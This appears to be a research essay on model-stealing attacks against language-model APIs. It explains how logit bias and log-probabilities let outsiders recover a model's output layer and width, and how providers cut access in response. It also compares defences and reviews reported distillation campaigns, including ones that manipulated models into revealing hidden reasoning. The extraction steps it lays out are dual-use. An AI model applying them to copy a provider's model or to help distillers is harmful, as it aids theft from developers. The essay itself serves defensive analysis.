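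The researchers checked each recovered layer by multiplying it by the square matrix that brought it closest to the real weights, then measuring the remaining error. The typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, and it ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006 for the six open models. A randomly initialized layer had an error of about 0.02.

The small errors show that the method recovered LLaMA 7B's output layer, because choosing the best square matrix can do little to make a poor copy look good. The layer has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Even with the best square matrix, a random layer of that size would match only about 13% of the real layer's variation (4,096 divided by 32,000).

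The researchers told every provider they knew to be vulnerable about the attack, including Google, whose PaLM-2 model was exposed to it. They also warned several companies whose services were not vulnerable to this version of the attack. They deleted the data they had taken from OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces before the paper came out.

Finlayson and colleagues had no such confirmation for their result. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 complete lists from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values fell sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which suggested a width in that range. But they guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two or sums of them. Any faulty lists would add spurious independent directions, so 504 of them could make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600.

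That would require about one list in twelve to be faulty. The researchers also considered 4,608 (4,096 + 512), which lies inside the measured range and requires few faulty lists or none. Their data therefore support an upper limit of about 4,650 much better than 4,096. The method worked on Pythia models with known widths, where the drop came at the correct width.

They inferred from the guessed width of 4,096 that gpt-3.5-turbo probably had around 7 billion parameters, since most known transformers of that width do, including LLaMA 7B and Pythia-6.9B. But a model's parameter count also depends on how many layers it has and how large they are. GPT-2 XL is narrower than Pythia-1.4B (1,600 against 2,048) but has slightly more parameters.

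Finlayson and colleagues also point out that the rule fails for mixture-of-experts models. These contain many alternative blocks of weights and use only a few of them for each token, so they can have very many parameters without being wide. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has about 120 billion parameters but a width of 2,880, well below 4,096. An outsider who doesn't know the architecture therefore can't reliably estimate the parameter count from the width.

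### How much of the model this is

LLaMA 7B's output layer contains 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is about 2% of the model. The share is 0.4% in LLaMA 65B, which is twice as wide and has the same vocabulary, and about 0.5% in gpt-oss-120b. The size of the unknown matrix G must also be subtracted from the total. For LLaMA 7B, G contains nearly 17 million numbers, equal to about 13% of the output layer.

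The attack does not produce a working copy of the model, because it recovers only the output layer and not the weights that turn text into the internal vector. In the toy case, someone with the output layer knows that the logits will be a, b, a + b and a − b, but has to query the model again to find a and b for a new prompt.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of recovering the output layer, although they thought it might help with other attacks. Finlayson and colleagues thought the most dangerous consequence might be that complete lists of log-probabilities become cheaper to collect, which would help someone train an imitation of the model by distillation. They also saw a benefit, because users can apply the same mathematics to identify which model produced an output.

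### Attempts to go deeper

The attack works because the model's last step is a single matrix multiplication. The earlier layers are nonlinear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to them. Older methods for recovering a whole network rely on making tiny changes to its numerical inputs, but a language model's user can only choose tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts.

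Researchers have since recovered deeper parts of transformers, but only by querying those parts directly. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, studied feed-forward blocks, which hold many of a transformer's weights and process each token's vector separately. They removed blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, fed them vectors of their choice and read the output vectors. With high-precision arithmetic, the typical error of their reconstructed blocks was below 1%. With the lower precision that models often use in practice, it was below 5%, but no reconstruction matched every stored weight. In a complete model, an attacker can't choose the vector that enters a block or see the one that leaves it. Shi and Fu write that working out a block's responses from the model's final outputs "remains unsolved".

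Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, had the same kind of access to blocks in small image classifiers. They used 8,193 queries to measure how a block's output curves as its input changes. From these measurements they recovered the directions of the weight vectors in the block's first layer, with an average cosine similarity above 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. The classifier with a rebuilt block made the same prediction as the original more than 92% of the time. An ordinary text interface doesn't provide this kind of access, but an outsider might get it if a company ran different parts of a model on different machines and exposed one of them.

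Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text, is a further difficulty. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that someone who can submit any vectors can exactly recover a simplified attention layer with a single head, using a number of queries proportional to the square of the layer's width. Large models use many heads side by side. The paper proves that different weights can produce identical outputs in this case, so exact recovery is impossible without further assumptions.

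Khilar makes a similar argument about the layer just below the output. In a toy model with a width of 64, he could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix, or add hidden units, without affecting any output. He concludes that the attack stops at one layer because the outputs don't contain the missing information, so a cleverer method would not help.

Khilar's argument is a good reason to think that nobody will recover the exact weights, but it protects a company less than it seems to. A thief doesn't need the weights that never affect the output. Different weights that produce the same behavior would be just as useful, and the argument doesn't rule out finding them. The share of hidden weights was also so high partly because the toy model's inputs used only 8 of the 64 available dimensions, and a real model's inputs probably use more. Shi and Fu describe a stronger obstacle, which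 is that an outsider has no known way to query an inner layer through text. Even the attack in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) stopped at the output layer. It recovered that layer of a small model from the model's choice of tokens alone, but left an unknown square matrix.

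## How providers have cut back log-probabilities

Companies have reduced access to log-probabilities in several steps since 2023. There is good evidence that OpenAI and Google made one of these cuts, in early 2024, to hinder the extraction attack. Later cuts went much further, and no stated reason for them has been found.

### Before 2024

In early 2023, the number of log-probabilities that OpenAI returned seems to have depended on the user. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compares models' answers with opinion polls, reports that OpenAI returned log-probabilities for at most 100 tokens per position, and AI21 Labs, another developer, for at most 10. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), a study of how expressions of certainty and doubt affect models, used a special research interface that returned them for 50 tokens per position, while OpenAI's standard interface returned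 them for five.

The length of the list matters most when an answer is missing from it. When that happened in the opinion study, the researchers could set only an upper limit on the answer's probability. They used the smaller of two numbers, the lowest probability on the list and the total probability left over after adding up the list. A shorter list usually ends at a higher probability, which makes the upper limit less precise.

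These limits applied to models that continue a text. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chat models at first returned no log-probabilities, as a user pointed out in *Is `logprobs` being deprecated*, a thread on the company's developer forum. OpenAI later widened access by adding them to its chat interface on 15 December 2023, according to its *Changelog*.

By then, OpenAI had already stopped users from combining log-probabilities with echo, a setting that returned the user's prompt along with the model's reply. The combination had let users see the probability the model assigned to each token of any text, including an answer the model would never have written. Extraction would also have taken fewer queries, because a single prompt of 1,000 tokens would have produced about 1,000 lists of log-probabilities, one for each position.

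Carlini and colleagues write that OpenAI ended this combination in 2023 but still allowed either setting alone. The change apparently took effect for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in October, while some older base models kept the combination. If that date is right, the change came before the researchers sent their warning in December, so it was not a response to it.

### The change of March 2024

Carlini and colleagues discovered their extraction method in 2020 but did not realize until October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. They tested it in November and warned the companies in December. After the standard 90 days that security researchers give a company to fix a problem, Google changed its interface. OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the researchers published their paper later that month.

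They describe the same defence at both companies, which limited users' ability to combine log-probabilities with logit bias. Developers' reports show in more detail what OpenAI did. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user found that logit bias still influenced which token the model wrote but no longer changed the reported log-probabilities. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another user found the same and noticed that the interface now returned up to 20 alternatives instead of five. OpenAI did not mention either change in its changelog, where that month's entries concern only a separate product for building assistants.

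The earlier toy model shows why the change stopped the cheap form of extraction. Before the change, a bias of 10 brought D, the least likely token, into the top-two list and so revealed its logit relative to C's. After the change, the same bias still makes the model write D almost every time, but the list shows C at −0.42 and B at −1.42, as it would with no bias.

If the interface also reported the real log-probability of the token in the reply, an outsider could still read off each token's value by forcing the model to write the tokens in turn. OpenAI's interface prevents this by returning −9999 for any written token outside the top 20.

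The longer list helps an attacker little. Finding a model's width takes logits for thousands of tokens after each prompt, and a list that logit bias doesn't affect shows the same 20 tokens each time an outsider repeats a prompt. OpenAI could therefore offer developers four times as many alternatives while blocking the fast attack. A slower attack that uses only logit bias and the model's output tokens remained possible, at roughly ten times the cost.

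The change inconvenienced some ordinary users. The developer who reported it had been using a bias of 100 to fill the list with a few chosen tokens, a convenient way to score a fixed set of answers. Other defences would have disrupted developers' work more. Carlini and colleagues also considered removing logit bias altogether, but noted that people use it to restrict a model's replies and to imitate the effects of further training. After OpenAI's change, logit bias and log-probabilities each still worked when used separately.

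### OpenAI's reasoning models

The next cut came with OpenAI's reasoning models, starting with o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. A user in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* wrote that none of the company's reasoning models since then had returned log-probabilities. A developer had started the thread after moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini and losing the log-probabilities he had used to judge how far to trust an answer.

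*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists the log-probabilities each major model returns and shows the same split between reasoning models and others. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025 without built-in reasoning, returned log-probabilities for up to 20 alternative tokens, while the reasoning models o1 and GPT-5 returned none.

The split was not perfect, because a chat version of GPT-5 that did not reason also returned no log-probabilities. A user who tested its settings one by one reported in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* that it accepted logit bias, which let developers change the model's token probabilities, but rejected requests for log-probabilities.

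GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, brought log-probabilities back in part. Developers could set its reasoning effort to "none", which was also the default, and it then returned some log-probabilities, although OpenAI had not announced this. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers compared several models with reasoning off:

- GPT-5.1 returned the written token's log-probability and up to five alternatives, the most they reported trying.
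- GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the written token's log-probability, but a request for two or more alternatives caused a server error.
- In a later test, GPT-5.4 accepted a request for 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

Hsiao reports a maximum of five for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the result probably depended on when someone tried. Some of the failures look more like faults than policy, because the developers received a general message inviting them to retry, whereas OpenAI has a specific message for models that don't allow log-probability requests.

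OpenAI stated openly in its release notes of 3 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra does not support log-probabilities. Developers also cannot turn off the model's reasoning or choose its temperature. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers switching to the new models, tells them to remove requests for log-probabilities unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Sol lacks that setting, but GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra have it, so they presumably still return some log-probabilities.

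OpenAI kept the restriction in its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit log-probabilities and to replace the "none" setting with "low". OpenAI's strongest public models therefore return no log-probabilities under any setting.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a partial substitute, the Decisions API, which uses GPT-6 Luna to answer up to 400 questions in one request. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* showed that the API can return a probability for each option the developer supplies. These probabilities are enough for classification, but they do not show which other tokens the model might have produced.

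OpenAI also plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return 20 alternatives without any condition on reasoning. OpenAI recommends replacing them with GPT-6 Luna, and GPT-5.1 with GPT-6 Sol, so developers who switch will have to keep reasoning off if they need log-probabilities.

### Google's launch and withdrawal

Google expanded access to log-probabilities for a while. On 16 July 2025, Dong announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, with 1 to 20 alternatives per position. He presented them as a way to see why a model chose one word over another, and suggested using them to check whether an answer drew on the documents supplied with a question. In his example, the average log-probability was highest when those documents were relevant.

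In a 2026 thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both still in preview, had returned log-probabilities until that day. Requests to them now returned the error "Logprobs is not supported for this model." A second user confirmed the change and guessed that Google was preparing to move the models out of preview.

This account helps explain a discrepancy in Hsiao, who dates the withdrawal to Gemini 3.1 Pro in one place and to Gemini 3.0 Pro in another. If both models lost the feature on the same day, which one appears to be the first without it depends on whether one tested Gemini 3 Pro before or after that day.

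The second user added that log-probabilities had also stopped working on Gemini 2.5. That loss may have been temporary or limited to some models, because a later report by J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, describes the feature as working perfectly on Gemini 2.5 Flash. J_Kvt found that the newer models returned no log-probabilities through either Vertex AI or AI Studio, Google's other service for developers, and asked whether this was a bug or deliberate, and whether the feature would return.

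In August 2026, a reply on Google's forum described the missing log-probabilities as "WAI" ("working as intended") and added that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". So the removal was deliberate, but the reply did not give a reason, say whether Google would reverse it, or cover Gemini 4.

### Who still returns them

According to Hsiao, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues add that the company never offered logit bias, so their attack did not work on its models.

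*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) provides the best evidence on smaller providers and companies that run other developers' models. It surveys OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The researchers sent a one-token request to all 813 model endpoints, each of which is one model at one provider, and 710 replied correctly. Of those 710, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities when asked.

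OpenRouter does not show everything that providers offer directly. For example, it rejected requests for fewer than 16 tokens from the GPT-4.1 models, although OpenAI's own interface accepted them, so the survey, which requested one token, probably missed those models. Among the endpoints that returned log-probabilities, those of xAI gave eight alternatives, those of Fireworks AI and Microsoft's Azure gave five, and those of the other providers gave 20.

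The table shows what the major models return as of early December 2026. The last two rows show the survey's results from a year earlier.

| Provider and models | Log-probabilities | Maximum number of alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes, until January 2027 | 20 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1 | With reasoning off, until April 2027 | At least 5 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | With reasoning off | 5, though one user requested 20 from GPT-5.4 without an error |
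| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Apparently, with reasoning off | Unknown |
| OpenAI: o1, GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | No | None |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 | Yes | 20 |
| Google: Gemini 3.X | No | None |
| Anthropic: all Claude models | No | None |
| xAI, through OpenRouter | From at least some endpoints | 8 |
| Azure and Fireworks AI, through OpenRouter | From at least some endpoints | 5 |

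### Stated and unstated reasons

There is strong evidence that extraction caused the changes of early 2024. Carlini and colleagues write that OpenAI and Google acted in response to their attack. The dates fit, and both companies adopted a defence the researchers had proposed.

Neither OpenAI's release notes and guides nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason for the later removals. The error that OpenAI's reasoning models return, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", does not explain the restriction either. At least four motives are plausible, and several may have played a part.

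Companies may withhold log-probabilities to prevent copying. Someone training an imitation can learn more from even a short list of alternative tokens than from the written token alone, so a company has a reason to hide these lists for its best models. OpenAI withholds them for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But developers can't turn off reasoning in those models, so a rule against log-probabilities during reasoning would produce the same result. OpenAI also brought log-probabilities back for GPT-5.1, its newest flagship at the time, which would be odd if copying were the main concern.

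The rule may instead be related to the models' reasoning. OpenAI does not show developers its models' full reasoning, and log-probabilities for the hidden tokens could reveal part of it. The company could return log-probabilities for the final answer only, but after a model has reasoned, they make many answers look more certain than they are. This explanation fits most of OpenAI's models, though not the chat version of GPT-5. It fits Google less well, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons and did return log-probabilities.

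The way models are served may also explain the cutbacks. One user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* speculated that OpenAI had been running a separate softmax to produce the reported log-probabilities, so that it could hide special tokens and the probabilities of unlikely ones, and then stopped. The server errors with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are consistent with a feature that takes effort to maintain, but nothing confirms the user's account.

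Cost or lack of demand could also explain why providers withhold log-probabilities. Many of the endpoints on OpenRouter run open-weight models, and hiding log-probabilities doesn't protect weights that anyone can download. If most endpoints still don't return them, some providers must have reasons unrelated to theft. Demand for log-probabilities may be falling. When Hsiao used GPT models to grade summaries, the confidence that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 stated in words held up better on subjective questions than a score based on log-probabilities. He used a prompt designed to reduce overconfidence, and the result covers only one company's models and one kind of task.

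OpenAI's other restrictions don't show whether it withheld log-probabilities because of technical obstacles or for fear of copying. The company also removed control over temperature from the same models, which could mean that it fixed all the settings that affect how a reasoning model chooses its words. But Carlini and colleagues had warned in 2024 that free control over temperature could also leak logits over many queries, so removing it would also make sense as a defence. Better evidence would be if companies gave approved evaluators the log-probabilities they withhold from the public, which would favour fear of copying over technical obstacles as the explanation.

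## How much protection withholding log-probabilities gives

A thief may want a model's exact weights, or only a new model that behaves like the original. Withholding log-probabilities makes stealing the weights more expensive but does not prevent it. It protects less against imitation, because the thief can train a new model on the original's written answers.

### Exact recovery without log-probabilities

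If an interface offers logit bias, an outsider can recover the output layer without seeing any log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues tested several methods that use only logit bias and the tokens the model writes. The best took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the 0.25 needed by the method that also reads the top five log-probabilities. It was accurate to 18 bits (about five decimal digits), compared with 23 bits for the method that reads log-probabilities.

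They also calculated that, if logits are distributed evenly across their range, any method without log-probabilities needs at least about three queries per logit to recover it to 18 bits of precision. Withholding log-probabilities therefore permanently increases the number of queries the attack needs.

Withholding log-probabilities raises the cost, but a company could still afford it. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough complete lists from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $512 with log-probabilities and $16,384 without them. The second figure assumes an older method that takes eight queries per logit. At 3.7 queries per logit, the cost would be about $7,600.

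Removing logit bias has a much larger effect. Every attack that Carlini and colleagues developed for commercial interfaces needs logit bias, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete lists of log-probabilities without it. A top-20 list alone reveals too little, because each new prompt to a model as wide as gpt-oss-120b produces an internal vector of 2,880 unknown numbers, while the list gives only 20 values. More prompts therefore add unknowns faster than measurements.

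Logit bias was the larger weakness, because the attack could work without log-probabilities but a short list of them was not enough without logit bias. Yet the chat version of GPT-5 reportedly withheld log-probabilities, which an evaluator would use, while still accepting logit bias, which the attack requires.

### Comparing the defences

Carlini and colleagues discuss several other defences. The last column of the table covers the earlier case of a multiple-choice question that a model refuses to answer.

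| Defence | What it stops | What users lose | Can an evaluator still compare the options beneath a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove log-probabilities but keep logit bias | Only the cheap form of the attack | Confidence scores | Yes, with more queries |
| Remove logit bias | All the attacks known in 2024 | Control over which words the model prefers | Yes, if the letters are in the top k |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | The attack, according to Carlini and colleagues | The ability to make a token more likely | Yes, and banning refusal words may help |
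| Forbid logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request | Only the cheap form of the attack | An easy way to score a fixed set of answers | Yes |
| Add noise to the logits | Accurate recovery, if there is enough noise | Precision | Yes, unless the options are close |
| Limit biased queries per prompt | Collection of enough logits for one prompt | Some privacy | Yes |
| Detect suspicious queries | Attackers who don't disguise their queries | Some legitimate requests, through false alarms | Yes, unless the evaluator also looks suspicious |
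| Change the output layer | The attack itself | Speed, or the cost of a new model | Yes |

If log-probabilities are withheld but logit bias remains, the bias can help an evaluator as well as a thief. The evaluator can add the same bias to all four option letters, which makes the refusal less likely without changing the ratios between the letters. In the earlier example, the refusal had a probability of 0.90, and B had 70% of the probability shared by the letters. A bias of 10 on each letter would make the model about 2,400 times as likely to write a letter as to refuse, and about 70 of 100 samples would be B.

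Noise would leave a lead like B's intact, since B's log-probability is 1.95 above A's. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every logit would typically shift that difference by only 0.14, though options that were 0.1 apart could easily change places. The company would also need to add the same noise each time someone repeated a prompt, because an attacker could average out fresh noise. Rounding the weights does not stop an attacker from finding the model's width. When Carlini and colleagues reduced LLaMA 7B from 16 bits per weight to 8 and then 4, they found the same width with the same number of queries.

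A limit on biased queries works because an attacker needs logits for a number of tokens greater than the model's width. At five logits per query, a model with a width of 2,880 would need a limit below 576 queries per prompt, which few customers would reach. But a limit calculated from the width would reveal the width, and an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. To prevent that, the company would have to pool records of all its users' queries, which puts their privacy at risk.

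Detection tools already exist for other attacks on machine-learning models, but attackers can often evade them.

Changing the output layer would remove the weakness itself. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting it into two layers with a nonlinear step between them, but the second layer would have more weights than the square of the vocabulary size. For gpt-oss-120b, that is over 40 billion weights, compared with 579 million in its current output layer. Finlayson and colleagues point to existing designs that avoid the weakness and perform well, although a company would have to train a new model to use one.

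A company can also add false dimensions to a finished model. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. This hides the width, but the matrix an outsider recovers still contains the real output layer.

Of these options, removing logit bias is the best for evaluators and companies together, because it stops the known attacks more effectively than removing log-probabilities does and lets evaluators keep the top-k list. But developers could no longer use logit bias to control a model's replies.

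### Why a list teaches more than a word

In distillation, the model that someone copies is the teacher and the new model is the student. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, compare two ways to train the student. If the distiller has only the teacher's text, the student minimizes

Loss from text = −log q(a)

where a is the token the teacher wrote and q(a) is the probability the student gives it. If the distiller has the teacher's full list of probabilities, the student can minimize

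Loss from list = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v)), summed over every token v

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v. This loss is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's at every token.

Take the four-word vocabulary again, with a student that starts by giving each word a probability of 0.25. The loss from the list is 0.17. The last three columns show how strongly one training step pushes each of the student's logits up or down:

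| Word | Teacher | Student | Push from the full list | Push if the teacher writes "all" | Push if the teacher writes "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.25 | +0.19 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.25 | +0.08 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.25 | −0.17 | −0.25 | +0.75 |

The full list pushes every word in the right direction. A single written word pushes up only itself, even when it is an unlikely choice such as "that", which the teacher writes 8% of the time. Over many samples, the average push from text equals the push from the list. For "all", the average is 0.44 × 0.75 − 0.56 × 0.25 = 0.19. Text therefore gives the same information, but much more slowly. Estimating the 0.44 to within about one percentage point would take roughly 2,500 samples at that position.

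The list helps less where the teacher gives nearly all the probability to one token, because the written token then provides almost as much information as the list. In OpenAI's sample reply, that was true of most tokens after "Hello".

A distiller who sees probabilities for only the top k tokens can rescale both models' probabilities so that each set adds up to 1 over those tokens, then use the same loss. With only "all" and "the", the teacher's probabilities become 0.57 and 0.43, and the student's become 0.50 each. The loss falls from 0.17 to 0.01, although the student still gives far too much probability to the two missing words.

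Longer lists usually leave out much less of the probability. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (Ghita and Desai, 2026) found that the 15 most likely tokens held at least 99% of the probability at 93% of positions in text run through the model Qwen3-4B.

### How much lists add in practice

Ghita and Desai used Qwen3-4B to train students with 1.7 billion parameters. Students that learned from the top 15 tokens scored 47.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while those that learned from all 151,936 scored 47.4%. A list shorter than OpenAI's maximum of 20 may therefore be about as useful to a distiller as a complete one.

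All the students in that experiment scored below the 1.7-billion-parameter model they started from, so the result provides little evidence about how well lists transfer new abilities. No student learned from text alone, so the experiment also doesn't show what a list adds to text.

Short lists also failed for students from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. These students did about as well with the top 131 tokens as with the full list, but with the top 13 or 26 they didn't write the marker that ends their reasoning. The Qwen students avoided most such failures because Ghita and Desai always added the reasoning markers to the list.

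*Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) reports a larger loss from short lists. When models with 300 million parameters were trained from scratch, lists of up to 100 tokens that covered 98% of the probability gave only 47% of the improvement over ordinary training that full lists gave. Short lists may be less useful for training a model from scratch than for adjusting one that already knows language.

Wang and colleagues did compare text with probabilities, using full lists. The table shows average scores on tests of general reasoning, mathematics and programming:

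| Teacher and student | Subject | Text only | Full lists | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion to 1 billion parameters | General reasoning | 16.4 | 23.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion to 3 billion | General reasoning | 52.5 | 51.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion to 1.5 billion | Mathematics | 52.4 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion to 1.3 billion | Programming | 44.7 | 46.8 | 47.9 |

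Training on full lists of log-probabilities beat training on text by about 7 points for Llama, but by only 1 or 2 points in mathematics and programming. For Qwen2.5, text did slightly better. The Llama result may exaggerate the benefit, because the student trained on text had learned very little. It scored 22.5% on MMLU, a test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%.

Combining text with lists worked best in all four cases. Wang and colleagues explain that at some steps a single wrong token, such as a wrong sign in a calculation, ruins the answer, while at others several words would do. Training on text helps with the first kind by making the student commit to one token, and training on lists preserves the alternatives in the second. But the combined method also changed the loss from text, so the lists do not account for all of its gain. A simple weighted average of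 the two losses scored 24.2 for Llama and 53.6 for Qwen2.5.

A competitor would probably gain less from lists of log-probabilities than these students did. In each of these comparisons, the teacher and student came from the same family, and the formula works directly only if both models divide text into the same tokens. If the teacher splits "Middlemarch" into "Middle" and "march" and the student splits it into "Mid" and "dlemarch", the distiller has to convert one set of probabilities into the other, which isn't necessary when training on the teacher's text.

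Commercial interfaces also rule out one of the more useful forms of distillation. As *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) explains, the student can write its own text and learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to each next token. This trains the student on situations it actually encounters. But an interface that returns log-probabilities only for the teacher's reply can't score the student's text in one pass.

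Log-probabilities therefore make distillation more efficient, though how much varies widely with the models and the task. A distiller without them can often compensate by collecting more text.

### Distillation campaigns against commercial models

Companies' reports from 2026 describe distillers who did this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They wanted examples of reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write out reasoning that might have led to a finished response. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

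Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter in which Anthropic attributed a later, larger campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba, with 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report, reports 151 million exchanges for another Alibaba operation.

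Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes over 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. One instruction was to think in the same language as the user. Google says it detected the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI said that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes another operation, which began in early July. Its operators manipulated conversations so that the models would reproduce their hidden reasoning, without breaking into any system.

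The companies differed in what they let users see at the time:

| Company | What it reported | Log-probabilities at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tens of millions of exchanges with Claude | None from any Claude model |
| Google | Over 100,000 prompts seeking Gemini's reasoning | Up to 20 alternatives from Gemini models on Vertex AI, from July 2025 |
| OpenAI | Collection of outputs by DeepSeek, and a campaign to extract hidden reasoning | Up to 20 alternatives from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but none from models while they reasoned |

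Anthropic's case is the best evidence that withholding log-probabilities doesn't prevent large-scale distillation, because Claude has never returned them. Google's case suggests that distillers may prefer a model's reasoning to its log-probabilities even when both might be available. But Google could report only what it noticed, and a distiller who requested log-probabilities along with ordinary answers might have looked like any other customer.

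Harvested text is also useful in more than one stage of training, even without the teacher's probabilities. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes how a student trained on good examples can solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning, where a model practises and is rewarded for success. The student can then learn from harder problems than it could have attempted before.

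The figures come mainly from companies with an interest in the matter. Anthropic, for example, cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) also accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. The number of exchanges indicates how much text someone collected, but it doesn't show how much the student model improved.

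Most of the defences that companies describe target users' behaviour. Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts and repetitive prompts, checks the identity of some customers more carefully and shares information with other companies. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* lists three warning signs that OpenAI uses: scoring the models' responses, trying to extract their reasoning and generating large amounts of training data. Google also uses defences that can make a student model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse.

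Other defences against distillation may work much better than hiding log-probabilities. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut distillers' data collection by around 90 to 99%. Claude returned no log-probabilities before or after the change, so the whole reduction came from other defences.

### Small known harms and unknown attacks

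Carlini and colleagues asked at the end of their paper whether attacks like theirs threaten companies more than distillation already does. So far, distillation looks like the greater threat. Their attack recovered one layer, which had no immediate practical use, whereas distillers have collected tens of millions of answers and, according to the US agencies, used them to train competing models.

Finlayson and colleagues argue that the known harms of their own method are small. Knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor much, because performance also depends on training data, human feedback and many engineering choices that the interface doesn't reveal. Complete lists can help someone reconstruct a hidden prompt, the instructions a company places before a user's text, but companies should not keep secrets there anyway. The most serious harm they identify is that complete lists become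 cheaper to obtain. Ghita and Desai's results make this less worrying, because their main student model learned no more from complete lists than from the top 15 tokens.

Complete lists of a model's log-probabilities could also help companies detect theft. The lists follow a pattern set by the model's output layer, so a company that suspects a rival of running its stolen weights could compare the two models' patterns. A thief could avoid detection by retraining the model slightly, and the test would not catch a student model distilled from the original, which has its own output layer. Customers could use the same pattern to check whether a company had changed a model without telling them.

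The argument for caution is that nobody knows what later attacks will achieve. Carlini and colleagues expect that future work may recover many more bits of a model, and that a stolen output layer could improve other attacks. A company also can't take back log-probabilities it has released, so an attacker could store them until someone finds a better use for them.

This argument is partly right, but it applies more to some features than to others. The known attacks depend on settings that let outsiders change a model's probabilities and measure the result. Logit bias is the main one, and free control over temperature may be another. A short list of log-probabilities that users can read but not influence is much less useful to an attacker. Stored lists also lose value as models age. GPT-4.1, for example, will have been available for only 21 months when OpenAI shuts it down in January 2027.

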